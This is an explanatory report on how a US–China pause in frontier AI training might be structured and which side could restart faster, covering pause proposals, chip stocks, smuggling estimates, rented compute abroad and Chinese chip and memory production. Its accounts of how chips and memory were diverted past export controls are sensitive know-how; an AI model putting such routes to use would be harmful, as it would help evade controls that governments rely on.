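# Restarting frontier AI training after a US–China pause: which side could scale up faster

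## What a US–China training pause would stop and what it would leave running

Frontier AI models are the most capable models at a given time. Companies train them on very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a US–China training pause, both countries would stop these training runs, either under an agreement or through matching pledges. No such pause exists as of December 2026.

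More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter prompted *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and other writers have drafted whole treaties. Most of this work covers how to begin a pause and how to check that both sides keep to it. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranks the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of going too slowly. It cites the record of arms control: New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI pause ended that way, both countries could resume training at once, and which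 one led would depend on what each had kept, built or prepared in the meantime.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute means computing power. Engineers measure the compute that goes into a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each one an addition or multiplication. Training sets the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The computer runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

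Companies use largely the same chips to train models and to serve customers. A ban on training therefore leaves a company's chips in working order and earning money, and the company can begin training again by moving chips back from serving customers.

Nvidia, the leading US designer, has sold several generations of AI chips, and Chinese firms such as Huawei design their own, so comparing the two countries' chips requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100. A chip with three times the H100's rated speed counts as three H100e. The unit is crude because it overstates the performance of chips that have high rated speeds but too little memory or slow connections to other chips.

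An H100 is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 32 years. Ten thousand H100s would take 28 hours at full rated speed, or about three days at the 40% or so that a real run might achieve.

### Three kinds of pause

In a *production-continues pause*, both countries stop frontier training, but AI chip production, data center construction and inference continue. The simplest published version is the first option in the AI Futures Project's list, a rule that AI companies spend 100% of their compute on inference for outside customers. Any chip without a customer would have to sit idle. The group wrote this rule for US companies as a stopgap until better measures are ready, and suggests its domestic options could be used internationally with some changes. It thinks the US government could impose such limits with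 little setup time. The rule limits how companies use their chips but not how many they buy, so a company could come out of the pause with far more chips than it had going in.

Some progress would continue during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might generate training data early and store it for later, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to make inference cheaper. To limit this, it would have companies promise not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Under a US-only rule, those promises would bind only American companies. Meanwhile, US companies would be selling more model output than ever, and that output could be used for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. A mutual pause would need Chinese labs to make the same promises, and someone to check that they were not storing the answers.

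In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a much stricter scheme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. People could keep using existing AI systems. By the figures the paper cites, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public at the time, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban repeating that training run. Because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. The halt could last for decades. On hardware, though,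 the scheme comes close to a production-continues pause. Inspectors would track new chips as factories produce them, which assumes that the factories keep running.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a longer scenario from the AI Futures Project, relies on joint control of the chip supply. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would tell the few firms that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers. They would also trace existing chips (the planners think they could find 98.5% of them) and move them into data centers open to the other side's auditors. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. Training would continue at first under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would halt at systems about as able as the best human experts and spend about ten years making AI safe. Chip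 output would keep growing, so this halt would also be a production-continues pause, but each side could count the other's chips.

A *hardware-freeze pause* would stop the making or installing of new AI chips as well as frontier training. None of these three proposals calls for one, but Plan A would give governments the means to impose it, since governments that can tell a handful of factories where to ship can also tell them to stop. The argument for a freeze is that chips made during a pause would accumulate without being used for training, and both sides could start training a new model on them the day the pause ended.

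In an *open-trade pause*, the United States would agree to relax its limits on chip exports to China. This variant has the least support in written proposals. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, as an inducement for reluctant countries to join, but their treaty also relies on export controls. US policy is moving toward tighter limits. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centers in third countries, as CNA reported in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In the same week, though, Trump suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. For now the best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's older H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there is a "paucity of orders" for it,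 according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

If a pause bans only training runs that would surpass the best existing model, the trailing country may keep training until it catches up. A rule that limits AI compute to inference, or a cap on training FLOP, would stop both countries' large runs on the same day.

### Where the talks stand

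The two governments are discussing much smaller steps than a training pause. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed the likely topics as a shared grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI in wider exchanges between the countries. A training pause was not on the list. The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話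 登場* that the dialogue was confirmed for 27 November, but no results were known to have been published by early December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times for *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, as AiF reported in *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

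### Two measures of restart speed

"Who could restart faster" can mean two things, which may have different answers: how soon after the pause a side could finish its first new frontier run, or how large a run it could complete within a given number of months. A frontier run here means one that aims to beat the best existing model anywhere, so a Chinese lab that only improved on its own last model would not qualify while an older American model was still better.

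The side that starts training first can still fall behind within months. Suppose the United States can put 1 million H100e on a single run after four months of preparation, while China can put 200,000 on one after two months. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes no new chips arrive. Once preparation is over, a side with N chips that needed p months to prepare has done N × (m − p) chip-months of training by month m. After three months, China has done 200,000 chip-months and the United States none. They are level at four and a half months, with 500,000 each. By month six, the United States has done 2 million and China 800,000.

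Who finishes first then depends on how much training it takes to beat the best existing model. If it takes 400,000 chip-months, China finishes at month four and the United States about two weeks later. If it takes 600,000, the United States finishes at 4.6 months and China at five. The better-prepared side finishes first if the training run is small, but the side with more chips does if it is large. A claim that one country would finish first therefore means little unless it specifies a deadline and the size of the run.

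### The ranking before a pause

The United States currently leads in frontier AI. The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

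The true gap is probably wider, because Epoch dates models by public release. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, which would make the US lead about nine months. The size of that adjustment is one writer's judgment, but some upward adjustment seems right because each side would build on its best model after a pause, whether or not it had been released.

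The average also doesn't show how much of China's position comes from following closely behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated from past scaling that America's advantage in the compute available to top labs, roughly 16 to 1, should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. The remaining six and a half months are close to the gap Epoch measured, which lends the estimate some support, though IFP had little evidence for the size of the distillation effect. ChinaTalk suspects that following is worth somewhat more, because Chinese labs can also wait a few months to buy training data and practice environments at a fraction of the original price, and can adopt ideas that others have already proved. It estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without any of this help.

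Anson Ho of Epoch argues that there is little reason to expect labs with less compute to find software improvements faster than labs with more, since labs with more compute can run more experiments. This counts against the rival explanation that Chinese labs are close to American ones because a shortage of chips taught them to use chips better. Chinese labs have produced some celebrated efficiency gains, but American labs can adopt those too.

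The gap looks smallest in agentic coding, where a model writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little supervision. Chinese labs appear to have copied most heavily there. In February, Anthropic attributed some 16 million exchanges with its models to Chinese distillation campaigns. About 13 million of them came from MiniMax, which concentrated on agentic coding, and a later campaign by Alibaba ran to 151 million exchanges. Hiding a model's reasoning, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, protects coding less well than mathematics, because the customer still sees the model's actions and can test whether the code works. Anthropic says early evidence shows its defences cutting the harvested data by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. The small gap in coding matters more for a restart than the seven-month average across all skills would suggest, because most AI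 research is software work and a strong coding model can help build its successor.

During a pause, American labs would release nothing new, so Chinese labs could finish absorbing what was already public. If the rules also let them train up to the existing frontier, the seven-month gap might nearly close before training restarted. After the restart, they would have no new American model to copy until one was released, so their pace in the first months would depend much more on their own chips. The 13-to-14-month figure is therefore probably a better guide than the seven-month one to the underlying distance.

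## The AI chips each side would already hold

On the first day after a pause, each country could train only on chips it already had. Neither government publishes an inventory, so researchers estimate the totals from sales, court cases and news reports. The best estimates run to the end of 2025. Both stocks have grown since then, and they would grow further during any pause that let chip factories keep working.

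### Chips the two countries own

Epoch AI starts from deliveries by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, then uses company filings, analysts' estimates and reports of large orders to work out who bought the chips. Sales through 2025 came to about 20 million H100e. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of world AI compute at that point, up from 63% in early 2024. That was about 14 million H100e, of which Google held about 5 million. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, or a little more than 1 million H100e, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

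By this measure, five American companies owned roughly 14 times as much AI compute as all of China. The ratio needs several corrections to apply to a restart. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits each chip to the company that bought it, even when an AI lab rents it. It also counts chips not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. A pause would shrink that backlog, because installation could continue while training stopped, as long as there were buildings and power. For China, the count omits smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei.

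### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022, US rules have barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China. Epoch arrived at it by estimating the flow both where chips leave the legal supply chain and where dealers sell them inside China.

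The estimate of departures starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100e, nearly nine-tenths of it from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported some 50,000 more chips (about 111,000 H100e) than its data centers contain. Epoch discounts these cases because courts have yet to rule on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales up the total to include undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the trade is detected. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, compared with 1.1 million if every allegation were counted in full.

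Epoch estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger dealers between April and July 2025, when Washington also blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. It then adds about a fifth for buyers who bypass the dealers. This method gives a median of 700,000.

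The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch based it on the shares of tax evasion and corporate fraud cases that investigators catch, about 25% and 33%. The report's main text gives a range of 10–80% and a footnote gives 10–60%, and the narrower range would rule out some of the lowest totals. The final range also looks too narrow. The departures estimate runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million and the sales estimate from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined range is narrower than either because Epoch averages random draws from both, and averaging lets errors cancel if they are independent. These errors are only partly independent, since both lists draw on some of the same press investigations and may include the same chips.

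Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same inputs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It builds on an earlier figure of 140,000 chips for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch took its dealer model from the same work. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces, found 132 listings for banned chips, and calculated from the sellers' stated stock that about 100,000 H100s were on offer. It called that data patchy and probably unreliable. Single news stories can also change the estimates considerably. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

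Customs records are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the known cases, a $3 billion gap would be roughly 130,000 to 170,000 H100e through one country. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because customs services can classify the same shipment differently, but it is about the size to expect if the smuggled total were several hundred thousand H100e.

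The uncertainty matters more for judging export controls than for the ranking. Even with 1.6 million smuggled H100e, the chips in China would total about 2.7 million H100e, less than a fifth of what the five American companies own.

### China's total

ChinaTalk's count covers every route by which Chinese firms get compute.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
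| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The top three rows, which cover the chips inside China, total about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's median estimates for ownership and smuggling add up to roughly the same number, though this is partly coincidence. ChinaTalk includes about 200,000 H100e from Chinese makers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, but has a lower figure for smuggling than Epoch.

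A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China's labs would need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million H100e. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure uses the 16-bit precision common in training, it is about 1.6 million H100e, close to the count of chips inside the country. The 2.8 million would be 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* had put China's share at about 15%, which suggests that much of the apparent conflict with Epoch's 5% comes from what each estimate counts.

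Each American tech giant has more AI chips than all its Chinese rivals own combined. With rented chips included, China has 2.8 million, more than Meta's 2.3 million, though Google still has nearly twice as many as China. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* repeats the common claim that each giant has more chips than all its Chinese rivals combined, which is true only if rented chips are excluded.

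### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in the table and the least certain. Most are in Malaysia and Singapore. The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's model is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. ChinaTalk estimated the rest from tender documents and press reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals.

It seems that Chinese labs could use these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between countries. That delay would prevent a lab from splitting one run between Malaysia and China, but a run inside one Malaysian data center needs little contact with China until it finishes. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, describes how, in 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data.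 They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

The greater threat to this compute is a rule the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026. It requires a US licence for anyone who gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power through American chips. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and applies across linked data centers. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chinese firms would need more than 1,300 unlinked sites to rent a million H100e without a licence. Companies already renting out more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The requirement also covers renting chips to train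 models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Chinese firms' access to AI chips was already tightening. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* relays reports from Bloomberg and Reuters that by late November Asia had spare AI computing capacity and Zhipu, the Chinese startup behind the GLM models, had delayed its releases for lack of advanced chips.

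The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show, so a company such as ByteDance could keep large numbers of chips abroad for that purpose. The rule may also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that its export rules did not cover computing services, and that the department had backed a bill that would have given it the power it now claims.

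If a pause collapsed amid accusations of cheating, Washington would have strong reason to cut off Chinese labs' remaining chip rentals. American companies are short of chips, so these would soon be back in use. Amazon says it cannot meet demand for its cloud this year or next. A chip that a Chinese lab lost in Johor might end up training an American model. An open-trade pause could restore access through rental licences, but the United States could revoke them when the deal ended. It therefore seems safest to count rented chips as close to zero when estimating how fast China could scale up after a collapse. That leaves China with the 1.8 million H100e on its own soil, and the five American companies with about eight times as much.

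### Why the labs are 16 to 1 apart

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress's 16-to-1 ratio between top American and Chinese labs includes rented chips. Counting rented chips, the five American companies own only about five times China's total, so the difference between the two ratios must come from how much of each country's compute goes to its frontier labs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest American labs were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI was using 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1 million, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000, for a total of about 6.1 million. These estimates are highly uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. A million H100e is enough to run dozens of training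 runs of GPT-4's size at the same time.

If the 16-to-1 ratio compares the two groups of labs in total, Chinese labs had about 380,000 H100e, or about a seventh of the 2.8 million in ChinaTalk's count. The rest presumably goes to recommendations, advertising and cloud customers, which also occupy much of Google's and Meta's compute, and to the many smaller Chinese firms that buy AI chips. A ratio measured in 2026 would also be somewhat wider than one measured in December 2025, because OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute every year.

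Company spending supports a gap of this size. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. But MiniMax and Zhipu are startups, and ByteDance and Alibaba have far more money. 80,000 Hours gives the 16-to-1 figure as the ratio between the two countries' total computing power, but none of the chip stock estimates supports that.

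If companies resumed training with the chips they had been using, the US would have about 16 times as much compute as China. If each government could take over every chip within its reach, the ratio would be nearer 8 to 1, because a larger share of China's compute is outside its labs.

### From chips to usable compute

Four quantities determine how much training a side could do:

usable compute = chips × rated speed × share reassigned × fraction of rated speed achieved

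A count in H100 equivalents (H100e) already combines the number of chips with their performance. The share of those chips that a company or government moves to frontier training depends on what they were doing before. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research and development, according to Epoch. In 2024 the research share was larger, but most of it went to experiments rather than the final training runs of new models. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the other half with search, advertising and other products. In mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between frontier AI and recommender systems, and it has probably shifted towards frontier AI since. Epoch's estimates do not yet cover Chinese labs.

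Half is a reasonable first guess for the share of compute an American lab would keep for research, since OpenAI kept about that much away from customers while under heavy commercial pressure. If the pause moved all compute to inference, the lab would have filled the research half with paying customers and would have to cut some of them off to get it back.

Chinese labs probably achieve a lower fraction of their chips' rated speed. Software for Chinese chips tends to be buggy, unstable and badly documented, which is why Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years. Nvidia also will not service smuggled chips. The table assumes that American labs reach 40% of rated speed and Chinese labs 30%. The 30% is a guess, and so is the assumption that both sides reassign the same share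 of their chips.

| Stock | H100e | Share reassigned | Speed achieved | Usable H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five US labs | 6.1 million | 50% | 40% | 1.2 million |
| Chinese labs, at 16 to 1 | 380,000 | 50% | 30% | 57,000 |
| All chips inside China | 1.8 million | 50% | 30% | 270,000 |

On these assumptions, the American labs alone would have about 4.5 times the usable compute of all the chips inside China. To match them in training compute, China would have to use every one of those chips for training while the American labs freed only about 22% of theirs. That is conceivable if Beijing ordered a national effort and American companies were unwilling to cut service to their customers. Even then, the United States could bring in millions of H100e from outside the five labs.

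China's stock is more useful than its H100e total suggests. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban, which count for only 224,000 H100e because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But its fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 at inference, so H20s could serve customers while stronger chips moved to training. H20s could also help with training itself, because in reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is mostly inference. American firms now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times article. That is presumably a share of training compute, given how much compute OpenAI uses to serve customers.

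### What a pause would do to the stock

ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burned out. Good public figures on how many AI chips fail for good each year are scarce, so the rates here are only illustrative. If 5% of a stock failed beyond repair each year, 90% would remain after two years and 77% after five. At 10% a year, 81% would remain after two years and 59% after five. China's losses might well be higher than America's, because its firms cannot send smuggled chips back to Nvidia and would struggle to replace them. If the United States lost 5% a year and China 10%, an 8-to-1 American lead would grow to 8.4 to 1 after one year, 8.9 to 1 after two and 10.5 to 1 after five.

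Chips also lose value as better ones appear. Epoch estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a chip bought just before a pause would do 77% as much work as one bought for the same money a year later, 59% as much as one bought after two years, and 27% as much as one bought after five. The old chip would still run as fast as when it was new, and would fall behind only if someone had bought newer ones. In a hardware-freeze pause nobody would have, so chip failures would be the main source of loss.

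If factories kept making chips during a pause, the new ones would soon provide most of the world's AI compute. That compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, the chips in place at the start of a pause would provide a third of the total after one year, a ninth after two, and less than 1% after five. Growth will probably slow, but even if compute only doubled each year, the original chips would provide a quarter of the total after two years and about 3% after five. Each side's starting stock therefore matters most if the pause is short or chip production is frozen too.

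The American stock is also younger. World compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year, and most of it belonged to American companies. Nearly half of the compute China bought legally dates from before October 2023, when Washington tightened its export rules. That half includes nearly 200,000 A100s, a chip Nvidia released in 2020. After a five-year freeze beginning in 2027, any A100s that still worked would be at least nine years old.

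## How many new chips each side could make

The US leads China by even more in new chip production than in chips already in place. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all companies together had sold by the end of 2025. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, will make about 880,000. Whether that gap would persist after a pause depends on what limits each side's output and how quickly each could raise it.

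### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made separately. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints processors onto a 30-centimetre silicon disc called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A memory maker does the same with DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and then stacks eight or twelve DRAM dies to make HBM. A packaging plant places the processor dies and several HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The maker then tests the chips and scraps the failures or sells them as slower models.

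Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between a wafer entering the factory and the finished chip leaving it. So any chip finished in the first five months after a pause must come from a wafer started during the pause.

At every step some of the output fails, and the share that works is called the yield. For a given density of defects D, the yield of a die with area A is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

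so large dies fail far more often than small ones. If 70% of phone processors of 137 square millimetres work, only 12% of dies of 800 square millimetres will work on the same production line. AI processors are among the largest dies anyone makes. Packaging adds further losses, because one faulty part can spoil a chip that already contains several expensive good ones.

### China's processor wafers

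SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the processors for the AI chips of Huawei and most of its Chinese rivals. Export controls keep the newest lithography machines out of China, so SMIC creates its finest features by exposing each wafer several times on older machines, which takes longer and adds defects. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

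SMIC's yields are low. Only about a fifth of the largest dies it makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, work, according to Bloomberg figures in the Tom's Hardware article *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. Its main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, used two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400. If the larger die had a yield of 20%, the formula would give the smaller one a yield of about 38%, so each wafer would provide about twice as much working silicon.

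SMIC probably has enough wafers for Huawei even at those yields. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer fits about 80 dies the size of the 910C's. If a fifth of them work, and packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, making 1.5 million Ascends a year would take about 20,000 wafers a month, or a third of the 2026 capacity. With the smaller dies, it would take about 6,000.

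SMIC has other customers for those wafers, including Cambricon and phone makers. Its factories are nearly full, and its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that the industry expects a severe capacity shortage from 2027 until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026). The domestic lithography machine that the Chinese state newspaper presents as a sign of progress is a dry scanner, a simpler type than the immersion scanners needed to make SMIC's most advanced chips.

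Huawei is also building its own factories. By September 2025 it had bought more than $9 billion of equipment for them, partly to copy the machines, and its toolmaking company, SiCarrier, had raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues cited reports that these factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. That would add a lot of capacity, but the supply of processor wafers wasn't what limited Huawei. Until recently Huawei also had a reserve of dies made by TSMC, which had produced more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it in breach of export controls, mostly on orders placed through a front company called Sophgo. SemiAnalysis expected that reserve to run out by mid-2026.

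### China's memory

HBM is the tightest constraint on China's AI chip production. CXMT, the country's main DRAM maker, had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but only about 5,000 of them went into HBM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) projects that HBM will take 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It estimates that 35% of the DRAM dies CXMT makes for HBM function and that stacking succeeds 70% of the time, so about a quarter of the potential output is usable.

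CXMT has little commercial reason to expand HBM production quickly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a global memory shortage lifted CXMT's operating margin to about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. In the prospectus for its share listing, CXMT allocates 29.5 billion yuan to new production lines and research, and doesn't mention HBM. SemiAnalysis assumes in its forecast that Beijing will press the company to make more HBM. That seems likely, since state investors hold a large stake, but it means the 2027 and 2028 numbers are partly a guess about politics.

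China has relied on foreign memory for the past two years. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million HBM stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped about 7 million in December 2024, after Washington announced controls on HBM but before they took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got four-fifths of the total and will use up its share in 2026.

Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's HBM supply. Some Chinese companies get HBM through foreign offices or partner firms in third countries. Others import partly assembled modules that don't count as finished AI chips, then remove the memory and fit it to Chinese processors. Two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly supplied much of the smuggled memory. Epoch AI estimates the quantity from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the estimate highly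 speculative. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that this route had closed after they exposed it. Wang and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that HBM was still reaching China by other routes.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate by asking how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
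| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The units and the total are Epoch's median estimates. The split of H100e between chips follows from Epoch's rating of the 950 at about half an H100. By the same method, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power on average, for less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even at the ends of the confidence ranges most favorable to Huawei, that figure is only 6%.

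The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch's total. This is only partly independent evidence, because half of Epoch's count comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR. The total's accuracy therefore depends heavily on Huawei meeting its targets.

About 43% of the computing power in the table comes from chips with foreign memory that China may not be able to replace. The loss next year should be smaller than that suggests, because domestic HBM production is climbing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the figure of 240,000 950DTs with domestic memory would be four times higher if CXMT hadn't started the year with almost no HBM and memory wafers didn't take five months to become chips. A full year at CXMT's expected end-2026 rate would support about 960,000 such chips, or 480,000 H100e. With another 750,000 of the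 950PR, Huawei could almost match its 2026 total without using any foreign memory.

Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, so China as a whole would make roughly 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Companies such as Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren, Hygon and Moore Threads would make the remaining 220,000 H100e. Cambricon alone aimed to deliver about 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output, with ByteDance accounting for over half of its orders. That target fits Epoch's estimate only if Cambricon's chips average less than half an H100 each and the other non-Huawei firms make very few chips. But more Cambricon chips might not mean more Chinese compute, since Cambricon needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei.

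### What a 2025 forecast got wrong

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than its 2025 total of 805,000. They argued that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025, and that CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They did not expect Huawei to reach 1 million chips without more foreign HBM.

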